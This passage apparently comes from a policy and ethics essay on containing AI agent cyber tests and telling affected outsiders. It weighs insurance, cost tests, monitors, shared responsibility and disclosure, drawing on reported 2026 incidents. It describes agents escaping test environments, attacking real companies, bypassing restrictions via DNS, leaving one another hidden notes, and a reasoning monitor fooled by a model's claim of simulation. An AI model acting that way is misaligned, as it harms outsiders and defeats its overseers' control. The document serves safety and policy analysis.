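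Insurance works best when losses are independent. In the programme of 100 tests with independent risks, an insurer could charge £10,000 per test and expect to pay out about what it collects, leaving aside its own costs. If all 100 tests share one environment that might be open by mistake, the same premiums bring in £1 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of facing claims of around £100 million. It would have to charge more, cap its payments or require the tester to spread the tests across separate environments. A cap would leave victims without full compensation when the most people need it.

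The legal scholar Christopher Schroeder proposed a more radical scheme, in which people who create unreasonable risks pay for the risk itself. The money goes into a fund that compensates anyone harmed by that kind of activity. Under a version covering all open tests, the two institutes that took the same risk would each pay £10,000, although only one damaged a project, so their bills would no longer depend on luck. The owner of the damaged project would still be fully compensated, with £200,000 from the fund.

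Adar and Perry object that such a fund would be very expensive to run and would resemble a system of fines more than lawsuits. Those objections apply more strongly to replacing all of negligence law than to creating a fund for AI tests, where there are fewer organisations to charge. A fund would also help victims who can't tell whose agent attacked them. After the intrusions from Irregular's environment, in which models from several developers attacked the same domain, a fund could have paid for the damage first and divided the bill later. Setting the charges would be difficult, since nobody yet has good estimates of the risk from a new model.

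Testers often receive only a small part of what their tests are worth, so making them pay the whole charge into the fund could prevent worthwhile tests. A company that gains £5,000 from a finding that saves other people £30,000 won't run the test if it has to pay £10,000. In discussing pollution, Nozick argues that an activity should go ahead only if its benefits could cover the cost of compensating the people it affects, and that those who benefit should pay if possible. Air passengers, for instance, would pay for the noise near airports through their fares. By the same reasoning, taxpayers should probably cover some of the charge for a test that mainly protects the public, while a company should pay for a test that mainly helps it sell its model.

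None of this gives anything to an owner who was exposed to an unreasonable risk but lost nothing. Nominal damages might. Courts award these token sums, such as £1, when someone has violated a person's rights without causing a provable loss. They suit pure risk better than a payment of 10 pence does, because a court can use them to acknowledge a wrong without claiming to measure it. But awarding £1 to each of 100,000 owners would cost the institute ten times the expected loss, plus any legal fees. Adar and Perry would therefore let courts refuse individual payments when a risk affects very many people, and instead issue an order against the defendant or, if the conduct was outrageous, make a single punitive award. If the connection is still open, an order to close it would help the owners more than £1 each.

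## What testers must do to contain a test

Closing a connection before it causes damage is better than paying for the damage afterwards. But precautions cost money, slow research down and can make a test less informative, so testers have to decide when they have done enough. That depends partly on what is wrong with exposing outsiders to risk.

### A cost test for precautions

Suppose the institute plans the thousand-run test, which has an expected loss to outsiders of £10,000. An automatic monitor costing £4,000 would block attacks by familiar methods, which account for half of that loss. For another £8,000, the institute could pay people to watch for attacks by unfamiliar methods and stop them.

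On the expected-outcome account, the institute should compare the cost of each precaution with the expected damage it prevents, as in Learned Hand's standard for negligence. The institute must therefore install the monitor, which costs £4,000 and prevents £5,000 of expected damage, but need not hire the watchers, who cost £8,000 and prevent the same amount.

| Precautions | Cost | Remaining expected loss | Total |
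|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Monitor | £4,000 | £5,000 | £9,000 |
| Watchers | £8,000 | £5,000 | £13,000 |
| Both | £12,000 | £0 | £12,000 |

Testers need to consider precautions separately as well as together. An institute that looked only at full containment would see that it costs £12,000 to prevent £10,000 of damage, and might do nothing. It would be right to reject full containment as too expensive, but it would still be negligent for not buying the monitor.

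Equipment costs can also be spread across a whole programme. If the £8,000 paid for equipment that lasted ten tests, the cost would be £800 per test, and the institute would then have to buy the equipment. But computing costs recur with every run. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing its most capable training runs need. If the thousand-run test used £20,000 of computing, a monitor with the same overhead would cost £4,000.

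The weak point of the cost test is the estimate of expected loss. In AISI's July evaluation, agents went out of bounds in about 8% of runs, which is 82 times the rate assumed here. Suppose the institute thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that its new agent goes out of bounds that often, and that these acts would do damage as often as in the original example. The expected loss is then about £91,000 instead of £10,000. The watchers would prevent half of that loss, so they would be well worth their £8,000 cost. An institute that knows little about a new model should therefore often take precautions that its best guess about the risk would not justify.

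### What the other accounts add

The monitor is not enough under the near-zero standard from the Zika panel, because it still leaves about a 2.5% chance of damage to at least one project, down from 4.9%. The institute has to hire the watchers too. If it can't afford them, it has to seal the test or wait, whereas under the cost test it could go ahead without them.

McCarthy's right against every risk probably requires both precautions as well. Without the watchers, the institute would save £8,000 but leave the owners with £5,000 of expected damage. McCarthy thinks the good an infringement does probably has to be much greater than the burden it imposes, and £8,000 is not much greater than £5,000. If "much greater" meant ten times as great, a figure McCarthy doesn't give, the institute would have to hire the watchers unless they cost more than £50,000.

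A right against risk also rules out exposure that serves no purpose. If 800 of the 1,000 runs would be just as informative with the connection closed, the institute cannot justify opening it in those runs. Closing it would cut the expected loss to £2,000 before the institute spent anything on monitoring.

On Smith's account, the monitor alone doesn't remove any infringements, because the agent could still damage any of the 100,000 projects by an unfamiliar method, and that would need no special explanation. The monitor does make the test less dangerous by Smith's second measure, probability. Once the watchers are in place, damage would require them to fail in some way, which might be abnormal enough to need a special explanation.

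On the domination account, somebody outside the institute has to be able to check the test and stop it, which neither precaution provides for. As long as the institute alone decides how to contain its tests, outsiders depend on its goodwill, even if its containment is excellent. Containment is still necessary, since an overseer could approve a dangerous test.

| Standard | Monitor only | Monitor and watchers |
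|---|---|---|
| Cost test, on the original estimate | Enough | More than required |
| Near-zero risk | Not enough | Enough |
| Right against every risk (McCarthy) | Probably not enough | Enough |
| Right against harm that would be normal (Smith) | Not enough | Enough, if a failure would be abnormal |
| Domination | Not enough without an outside check | Not enough without an outside check |

The table omits the strict outcome-based account because that account doesn't require any precaution for its own sake. It says testers have a duty not to leave outsiders worse off, and they need to take precautions only to avoid breaching that duty.

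The other accounts all support precautions that take almost no effort. An institute should confirm that a supposedly closed connection is closed, tell the agent what is off limits and stop a run that goes wrong. It should also check whether anything real shares its fictional target's name. In the invented test, changing a shared name would only spread the same expected loss more evenly, which matters to the project's owner but makes no difference under the cost test. In Irregular's environment, changing the name might have prevented the intrusion. Anthropic reports that Claude attacked the real company after having difficulty reaching the simulated one.

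### The cheap precautions that testers missed

Much of what went wrong in 2026 failed even the cost test. For example, AISI relied on an outdated judgment that open internet access was acceptable. An estimate of expected loss depends on how well the tester knows the model, so testers need to redo it for each new model. AISI could also have reduced the risk with the fine-grained network controls it already used in all its other evaluations. Extending them to this one would have taken some work but no new technology. Before the incident, AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* had warned that testing agents without adequate safeguards could endanger critical systems.

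AISI hadn't told the agents to keep away from people on the internet either. It explains that such instructions had not clearly been necessary for models with alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developers intend. But a sentence in a prompt takes so little effort that it is worth adding if it has some chance of helping. Live monitoring would have taken more work, but most of the 19 out-of-bounds actions belonged to one sustained effort, so a monitor that ended the run at the first such action could have prevented most of the others.

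Anthropic had told its models in the prompts that there was no internet access. This was false, and worse than saying nothing, because it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic admits that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had spent months strengthening its own security but had overlooked evaluations, especially those that other organisations ran. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

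OpenAI's case is harder, because its test environment was meant to be sealed and the agents got out through a flaw nobody had known about. A tester can't find a flaw like that by checking the settings, but it can watch what the agents are doing. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents had been leaving one another notes on a message board for months without OpenAI's knowledge. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called close attention to agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring". His company was the one attacked, so some severity is understandable, but it is fair to expect anyone who runs a team of hacking agents to read their logs.

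### What they have changed

On 1 October, AISI announced that it had made the three changes it promised after its incident. It has tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. It says more work will follow this first phase. Its new rule that testers must justify each internet connection is close to what a right against risk requires.

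Later that month, AISI wrote that a test environment has to keep models from doing harm even when they act in ways nobody expected. The sensible reading is that testers shouldn't count on the agent's good behaviour as a precaution. Taken literally, the requirement is stricter than the near-zero standard and hard to combine with any real internet access, however well justified.

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices. By default, testers use a hardened environment with no internet connection and verify it before each evaluation. Before starting, they have the model look for ways out while it is offline and closely supervised. They confirm that the task has a solution, since agents stuck on an impossible task are more likely to look for one outside the test environment. They state the limits as instructions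 ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. A monitor watches each run and ends it if the agent breaks these limits. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop such behaviour.

When a test has several layers of containment, all of them have to fail before an outsider gets hurt. If two layers each fail once in 100 tests, both should fail together only once in 10,000, provided the failures are independent. When Anthropic checked whether its new monitors would have caught its incidents, the ones that block actions in real time did well. Another kind, which reviews a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. If the same false belief can cause both the agent's restraint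 and the monitor to fail, two layers may protect outsiders little better than one.

OpenAI went furthest in slowing its own work, and said it had adopted strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". It paused work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that it reviewed such work case by case before letting it resume. Cerrudo's *OpenAI AI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions via DNS* (2026) reports that in September an agent still got round the internet restrictions by another route that OpenAI had unintentionally left open, and that the company again paused tool-using work with its most capable models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* says that by November OpenAI had concluded that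 isolation alone could not contain its models, and was monitoring every internal use of them that involved tools.

How quickly a monitor acts matters as much as whether it detects a problem. In August, OpenAI set a goal of alerting its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes. The attack on Hugging Face averaged about 290 actions an hour, so agents working at that pace could take nearly 150 more actions before anyone heard about the first. An alert after half an hour can help stop a long campaign, but it does little to protect the first outsider an agent attacks. Anthropic's live monitor is meant to block an action before it happens.

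### Whether agents need the real internet

For a generation, technology firms have kept their sandboxes, the isolated environments where they run dangerous software, off the internet to prevent damage elsewhere. Security specialists are now debating whether to connect them, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). Dan Lahav, the head of Irregular, argues that testers can't measure what a model can do unless they get as close as possible to the threat they are testing for. Lahav's firm sells such tests, but UK AISI has also sought more realism. According to Ghanem's *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), it moved beyond ordinary capture-the-flag exercises partly because they were too simple and poorly represented how defenders monitor their systems.

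If a sealed test misses a dangerous ability, the developer may release the model with weak safeguards, and criminals could then use it against far more people than the test would have put at risk. Suppose that finding the ability would prevent £30 million of damage instead of £300,000. Even if opening the connection raised the chance of finding it by only one percentage point, it would prevent an expected £300,000 of damage, compared with an expected loss to outsiders of £10,000. On these figures the institute should open the connection, and refusing out of concern for outsiders would leave the public less safe.

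But these figures understate the risk of the open test. A model that could do a hundred times as much damage in criminals' hands would probably do more damage in a test too. If the expected loss to outsiders also rose a hundredfold, it would be £1 million, and the open test would again not be worth the risk.

The developer can also limit some of the harm from an ability that a sealed test misses. Such a test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, so the developer can add a margin for error, for instance by keeping strong safeguards on any model that comes close to a dangerous ability. These safeguards delay releases and sometimes block legitimate work. But much of that burden would fall on the developer and its customers, whereas an open test puts people at risk who have nothing to do with the model.

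The 2026 incidents give both sides some support. They revealed misbehaviour more serious than Anthropic's pre-release checks had indicated. The checks missed it partly because Anthropic had never tried a cyber exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built such exercises with a fake internet, and Mythos 5 behaved badly in them, so a sealed test can find this kind of behaviour once testers know to look for it. An open connection is most useful for finding behaviour nobody has thought of, but testers are also least likely to have taken precautions against such behaviour.

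Sealed tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In Anthropic's simulation, two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might not have taken those actions against real people. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues more generally that an ability shown in one setting may not carry over to another. This is a reason to make tests more realistic, but it doesn't support the argument that sealed tests leave the public in greater danger.

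Testers have options between a sealed network and the whole internet. AISI opened its connection partly so that agents could download tools, but it could supply many of those tools in advance. If testers want real targets, they could look for companies that agree to let an agent attack them, and allow connections only to those companies. Past exposure doesn't justify exposing more people, even if Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, was right when he told Bloomberg (in a report republished by Claims Journal) that models are already "being tested on the internet, intentionally or not, and the damage is done".

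*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of choosing between tests, which could help here. EU law requires a regulator's measures to be suitable, necessary and balanced. Applied to an evaluation, this means it must provide useful information about a risk, be no more burdensome than any equally informative alternative, and not impose a burden that clearly outweighs what it reveals. The paper, which Lahav co-wrote, includes realism among its criteria for a suitable evaluation.

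The burdens Mougan and colleagues discuss fall on developers and users, such as computing costs and interruptions to a service. If we also count the risk to outsiders as a burden, the second condition rules out an open test whenever we could learn as much from a sealed one. They also recommend starting with simple tests and moving to more demanding ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. In one simple test they discuss, testers show the model the section of code that contains a flaw. A model that clearly fails with that much help is unlikely to manage a real attack, so testers would have little reason to expose anyone to it on the open internet.

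### Who has to take the precautions

A test can involve a developer that supplies the model, an evaluator that designs and runs the test, and a contractor that provides the environment. AISI did the last two jobs itself in July, while Irregular built the environment that models from Anthropic and other developers got out of. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular.

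Shared responsibility is dangerous if each party relies on the other. Suppose one test in 100 has a connection left open by mistake, and a careful check finds nine out of ten such faults. If the developer and the contractor both check, and their checks are independent, only one test in 10,000 goes ahead with an undetected fault. If only one of them checks, one test in 1,000 does. If neither checks because each assumes the other has, the rate is still one in 100.

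Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it were solely responsible. Both parties should take that attitude, and Irregular has as much reason to as Anthropic, because a good check by Irregular would have protected outsiders from every developer's models. The owner of a server that an agent has broken into can't know who configured what, so it seems fair to hold both parties fully responsible and let them divide the cost.

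The contractor, evaluator and developer can still divide the work according to what each controls. The contractor is best placed to verify the connection. The evaluator writes the task, so it should make sure that the task has a permitted solution and that the fictional target doesn't share a name with a real one. The developer usually knows most about how the model behaves, and it can refuse to supply a version with reduced safeguards until the others have done their part. In AISI's case, the developers had not opened the connection, but they had allowed AISI to switch off the filters. If they knew that AISI's tests were connected to the internet, they should have asked how AISI would contain the tests.

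A developer could abuse this power by using safety conditions to prevent a test whose results it feared. AISI would find it hard to object because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Its access can also depend on other governments. In September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them.

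Common standards would make it easier to tell a reasonable condition from an excuse. OpenAI promised in August to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, handles requests for internet access and decides when a run must stop. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, consulted 39 experts on the risks of giving outside evaluators different kinds of access and on ways to reduce them. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) supports shared technical standards, but AISI says it isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers. A tester could therefore adopt all of these standards this year and abandon them next year, which is the kind of power that is objectionable on the domination account.

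The developers have given some outsiders access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring, under rules that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that their access looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. METR has wide access to transcripts and staff for its investigation of Anthropic's incidents. The investigation initially lasts eight weeks and continues only if both sides agree, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as long as it needs. These checks are much better than none, but the companies chose who carries them out, and the owner of a small firm still has no more say over the next test.

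### Questions to settle before a run

1. What could this test reveal with an open connection that it couldn't reveal with a simulated internet or with targets that have agreed to take part?
2. Whom could the agent reach, and does the fictional target share a name with anyone real?
3. What is the expected loss to outsiders with this particular model, and how far off could the estimate be?
4. Which precautions cost less than the damage they would prevent, once the testers spread the cost over every test that would use them?
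5. Has someone checked every route out of the environment, and confirmed that the agent can complete the task without leaving it?
6. What would have to fail before the agent could harm an outsider, and could a single mistake cause all of those failures?
7. Who is watching the run, and can they stop the agent before its next action?
8. Who at each organisation answers for each of these checks, and who outside them can call off the test?

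## What testers must tell the people exposed

When an agent strays outside a test, the people it reaches may never find out unless the testers tell them. Testers can warn people before a test, notify particular people afterwards, or publish an account for everyone. A warning lets people refuse or take precautions. Notice afterwards lets them repair damage, claim compensation and hear an apology. Other testers can learn from a published account, which is also the only way to inform people the testers can't identify.

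### What each account asks testers to say

On an outcome-based account, telling people matters only for its effects. If an agent has copied a firm's passwords, the testers must tell the firm so that it can change them before anyone uses them. If the agent guessed at passwords and failed, telling the firm might still help by revealing that its server allows unlimited guesses. But if the information would help neither the firm nor other testers, the testers may keep quiet.

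If a risk can wrong people without harming them, testers have a reason to tell the people they exposed, even when the information has no practical use. Testers who wrong someone and then say nothing act as if that person had no complaint. By apologizing, they admit that the act was wrong and that this particular person had a right to object, neither of which they admit by publishing a technical report with lessons for the industry.

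Not every exposure calls for an apology. Someone who takes a life-saving drug from another person's stockpile should leave a note, but more to explain than to apologise, because taking the drug was justified. An institute with good reasons for an open test likewise owes an explanation to a firm that its agent attacked, while a careless institute owes an apology. People don't leave their neighbours a note after making toast, so if McCarthy is right that even making toast infringes the neighbours' rights, most infringements must be too trivial to acknowledge. Smith doesn't need that exception, since on his account making toast infringes no right. But he does give all 100,000 owners in the thousand-run test a complaint, so each of them seems to be owed an apology.

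The domination account supports publication more than private apologies, because people can't challenge how a tester uses its power unless they know what it has been doing.

People can't consent to a test unless testers tell them about it in advance. Testers must also tell them afterwards so that they can claim compensation for any harm, because a firm that blames criminals for a break-in won't seek payment from the institute that ran the test. The prospect of such claims gives testers a financial reason to keep quiet, which would be stronger if people could sue over exposure alone.

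### Warnings before a test

Warning everyone online that an AI agent may attack them this month would be almost useless. Anyone who runs a server already expects attacks, and they couldn't use the warning to refuse this one. It might also help criminals, who could claim to be part of the test.

An institute could publish the dates of its open tests, the network addresses its agents use and a contact for complaints. An owner who noticed odd traffic could then quickly trace it and ask the institute to stop. The institute could also keep a list of organisations that want no contact with its agents, and block the agents from connecting to them. Silence from everyone else still wouldn't count as consent, because most of them would never hear of the list.

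Published addresses identify an agent only if it doesn't hide where its traffic comes from. In AISI's July evaluation, an agent sent traffic through Tor, a network that disguises the source of traffic, and AISI discovered the incident because its security monitoring detected the use of Tor. An institute that publishes its addresses would therefore also have to block its agents from using such networks.

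Testers also can't warn anyone about a connection they don't know is open. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, it didn't know whose they were, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised that its own agents were the attackers only after it contacted Hugging Face on 20 July for help revoking some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

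### What patients want to know about near misses

If a test put an outsider at risk but nothing happened, learning about the risk could be the only harm the test does them. Medicine has a similar problem with near misses, errors that could have hurt a patient but didn't because somebody caught them or the patient was lucky.

Hammami, Attalah and Al Qadire (2010), in *Which medical error to disclose to patients and by whom?*, surveyed 902 people at the outpatient clinics of a Saudi hospital. Each chose one of five statements, ranging from not wanting to hear about any error to wanting to hear about every error, even a wrong prescription that the pharmacist never dispensed. Of those surveyed, 35.5% wanted to hear about every error, 60% only about errors that had harmed them to some degree, and 4.5% about none. Women were more likely than men to want to hear about near misses (44% against 26%).

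Hammami and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 88% to 92% of patients wanted to know about near misses. Differences in culture or question wording might explain the gap. Even the lowest figure is more than a third, so never telling patients would disappoint many people, while always telling them would give many others news they didn't want.

Doctors are less keen to disclose near misses. MDedge, a medical news service, reports on a survey sent to 2,000 physicians in Washington State and 2,000 in Canada, of whom 63% responded. Among the American physicians, 98% thought that doctors should disclose serious errors, but fewer than a third thought they should disclose near misses. In *The intention to disclose medical errors among doctors in a referral hospital*, a survey of 276 doctors in Malaysia, 44.6% favoured disclosing near misses, 25.3% opposed it and the rest were unsure.

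*The views and experiences of patients and health‐care professionals*, a review of earlier research, quotes some of the reasons clinicians give against disclosure. One said, "My job is to relieve anxiety, not to create it." Another said near misses were so common that doctors who had to disclose them all would have no time to practise medicine.

Both reasons have some force, but the people who give them also benefit from silence. In the Malaysian survey, 35.1% of doctors said they might be less likely to disclose even a serious error if they thought the patient would sue. A roulette player who says nothing to spare the sleeper a month of fear also avoids prison. The player may be right that the sleeper would rather not know, but that decision should be made by someone who has nothing to lose from disclosure.

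A hospital could ask patients on admission whether they want to hear about near misses. Testers can't easily do this with strangers, because asking a maintainer "Would you like to know if our agent tries to trick you?" already gives them something to worry about.

The risk of causing anxiety is probably a weaker reason for silence in AI tests than in hospitals. A frightened patient might avoid treatment, but a maintainer who stops trusting a testing institute loses very little. A company's security staff routinely handle reports of attempted break-ins. On the other hand, doctors may have a duty of candour to patients that they don't owe to strangers, because patients have put themselves in their care. That difference matters less once an agent has attacked someone, because the testers are then answerable for the attack.

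Patients who hear about an error usually want an apology as well as the facts. Thomas Gallagher, who studied focus groups of doctors and patients, says in the University of Washington's *doctors should consider providing more information to patients about medical errors* (2003) that patients took a missing apology to mean that the doctor didn't see how upsetting the error was. Doctors wanted to apologise but feared legal liability, and some hospitals told them to disclose errors without implying blame. This is weak evidence for contacting people who suffered nothing, because these patients were thinking about errors that had upset them, but it is better evidence that testers who do get in touch should apologise if they were at fault.

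Anthropic, AISI and Irregular each published a report explaining what went wrong in their incidents and what they were changing. None of the reports contains an apology, though the organisations may have apologised privately to the people their agents attacked. By the standard Hammami and colleagues describe for medicine, a full disclosure includes an apology, an acknowledgement that an error occurred, and an account of what it was, who made it, why it happened and how the institution will prevent another.

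### When very many people faced a small risk

Hospitals sometimes discover that they have cleaned equipment such as endoscopes incorrectly and may have exposed many patients to HIV or hepatitis. *Evaluating the implementation of a national disclosure policy for large-scale adverse events* notes that the risk is often very low or uncertain, and that hospitals struggle to decide whether to notify patients when they know of no infections. The US Veterans Health Administration requires its hospitals to notify patients, partly so that each patient can take any necessary action.

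A patient who hears about a badly cleaned endoscope can have a blood test, but a maintainer whose project an agent never approached has nothing comparable to check. The endoscope example therefore supports telling many people when some of them might have suffered undetected harm, but not when the testers know that nobody was harmed.

Suppose each owner in the thousand-run test would need ten minutes, worth £5, to read a notice and check the project. Notifying all 100,000 owners would cost them £500,000, 50 times the expected loss from the test. Now suppose the institute knows from its records that the agent planted malicious code in one project, but not which one. The code will do £200,000 of damage unless somebody finds it. Notifying everyone would still cost more than it saved. But if the institute could use its records to narrow the search to 10,000 projects, notifying their owners would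 cost £50,000, and the institute should do it, provided the owners' checks would find the code.

Individual apologies to all 100,000 owners would be just as expensive, and most owners would probably find them baffling. A public apology seems enough for a risk of 1 in 2 million. A railway that finds it has run trains with faulty brakes for a week can apologise to its passengers with a poster in each station, and few would complain that they hadn't received a letter. If one owner in 100 spent ten minutes on a public notice about the test, the cost would be £5,000, and it would fall on people who had chosen to read the notice.

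Testers should send a letter to the owner whose project shares the fictional target's name, even if the agent never approached the project. The owner faced a 1 in 40 chance of damage, and one letter takes almost no effort to send. The letter might also prevent harm, because other testers may be using the same name.

### What testers told people in 2026

Most of the dates below come from the testers' own reports. Google's come from Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). The last row is about a German software wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents filled it with thousands of messages to one another.

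| Incident | When the agents acted | Detection | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, Irregular's environment | April onwards, plus a January run found later | Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July, with one of three organisations still not reached on 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's models, Irregular's environment | Date not given | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
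| Google's models, Irregular's environment | May | Irregular told developers in late July | Date not given | 18 September |
| AISI's evaluation | 25–28 July | AISI, 28 July | GitHub before publication; no date given for others | 4 August |
| OpenAI's tests, Hugging Face | From 10 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI recognised its own part on 20 July | 20–21 July | Hugging Face 16 July, OpenAI 21 July |
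| OpenAI's agents, German wiki | 24 May–22 June | A moderator in June; visits from OpenAI's own network began on 21 June | OpenAI still notifying less affected parties in early September | Outside researchers 4 September, OpenAI 5 September |

Constantin dates all the events in Irregular's environment to May, but Anthropic, which could check its own transcripts, dates its earliest ones to April. Irregular's statement that there was one underlying issue suggests that the environment was open in both months.

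Anthropic notified the organisations three days after finding the incidents, but an organisation that its models entered in April had by then gone about three months without knowing. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. A duty to tell people therefore does little for them unless testers must also look for incidents. AISI says it is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

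OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to begin its own review two days later. Anthropic found the incidents the next day. Within a week, Irregular had told other developers about the fault in its environment. One company's admission thus led to notice for people whom other companies' models had attacked, which is a strong outcome-based argument for publication.

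Google contacted the companies whose systems its model had entered but, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), didn't think the hacks required public disclosure. Google confirmed the hacks about seven weeks after Irregular had told developers, and Sabin notes that the Wall Street Journal reported them first. On an outcome-based account, Google could reasonably defend its decision by saying that the victims already knew and that other testers had already learned the lesson from Anthropic's report. But without public disclosure, outsiders whom Google's model could have attacked but didn't had no way to find out. On the domination account, they needed to know how Google was using its power over them, whether or not the information was useful to other testers.

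Testers don't have to name the victims when they publish. Google didn't identify the three companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s Gemini AI Carried Out Cyberattacks, Guessed Passwords* (2026). Anthropic held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations involved. Both were right, because naming a company could attract attackers before it had fixed its systems.

Notifying an organisation doesn't always inform the people whose accounts or data it holds. OpenAI (2026) found that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, including two that they had only read. OpenAI promised to notify the owners of the services, so the account holders would hear about it only if the services told them. Anthropic notified the company whose users' chat histories Opus 4.7 had collected. The company is usually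 the right one to tell its users, and it would be awkward for a tester to write to them at email addresses its model had stolen. But the tester should ask whether the company has told them, and help if it hasn't.

### Deadlines and central reporting

In September, OpenAI set deadlines for publishing incidents in which its models misbehave. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company will publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those that involve third parties, will generally take longer, although OpenAI may issue an initial notice sooner. Employees who think an incident should be made public can appeal to senior leadership if their colleagues overrule them.

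Testers may be right to wait longest before publishing cases that involve outsiders, because a hacked company needs time to close the hole, but that doesn't justify a delay in telling the company itself. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws OpenAI finds in other people's software, likewise sets no strict timetable. Its grounds for publication include the vendor's permission, evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, and the vendor's failure to act. Under that policy OpenAI reports a vendor's own mistake to the vendor, whereas after an escaped test the tester has to report its own mistake to the victim, and it shouldn't delay doing so to avoid embarrassment.

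Official reporting deadlines don't guarantee that outsiders hear anything. The EU's code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the reports go to regulators rather than the public, and that the wiki incident doesn't fit either category.

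A rule that requires disclosure only after serious harm will miss incidents like this one. The agents made roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki, and when a moderator started deleting them, the agents put up backup pages. OpenAI treated the episode as a research finding and didn't disclose it until outside researchers had. The harm to the moderator was small, but an early message from OpenAI would have told the moderator whom to ask to stop the posts.

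Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, propose a central body that would receive reports of flaws in AI systems and pass them to everyone they concern, partly because a flaw in one system often exists in similar ones. A standard form would record the system's name, the time, a description of the flaw and instructions for reproducing it. Developers would also promise not to sue researchers who followed their rules.

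The proposal is mainly about how researchers report flaws to the organisations that can fix them, but the same body could also help outsiders. In the Irregular case, it could have alerted all the developers at once and given a company attacked by several models one full account instead of several partial ones. Irregular timed its own report to follow its customers' public statements, which lets one slow customer delay the information for everyone else. The body could also decide whether to tell people about near misses, since it would have less to lose than the testers. The standard form would need an extra entry to record who was exposed.

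Such a body would be more useful if it also collected reports of tests that hurt nobody. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on a theory that severe accidents are inevitable over time in complex systems. If that is right, testers will need to learn mainly from the many failures that do little damage, because serious accidents are too rare and too harmful to rely on for lessons.

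### Whether a total is enough

Testers have said very little about the runs in which no agent approached an outsider. Anthropic reported reviewing 141,006 runs, and AISI reported that agents stayed within bounds in 112 of 122 runs. People who were exposed but never approached have received no notice beyond totals like these.

On the strict outcome-based account, the people exposed need only the total number of runs, but on a risk-based account they need more, because a total doesn't show what they were exposed to. Anthropic's total doesn't show how many runs had a working connection. AISI's is more informative, because every run it counts had a working connection and AISI says how many involved each of the two models that misbehaved. But it covers only one evaluation, and AISI's incident report gives no figure for earlier runs with open internet access.

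A useful public notice would give the number of runs with a live connection, their dates and the models used. It would describe the agents' task, the controls on them and the outsiders they were most likely to attack. It would also include the testers' estimates of the risk before and after the test. If the institute in the thousand-run test reported only "1,000 runs, no incidents", the owner with the shared name would not learn of the 1 in 40 chance of damage.

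One of Anthropic's models scanned roughly 9,000 targets, but the company's report doesn't mention any notice to the owners of systems the model scanned but didn't enter. Writing to the owner of every scanned system would be excessive, since scans are common and usually harmless. Anthropic could instead publish the times of the scans and the addresses they came from, so interested owners could search their own records.
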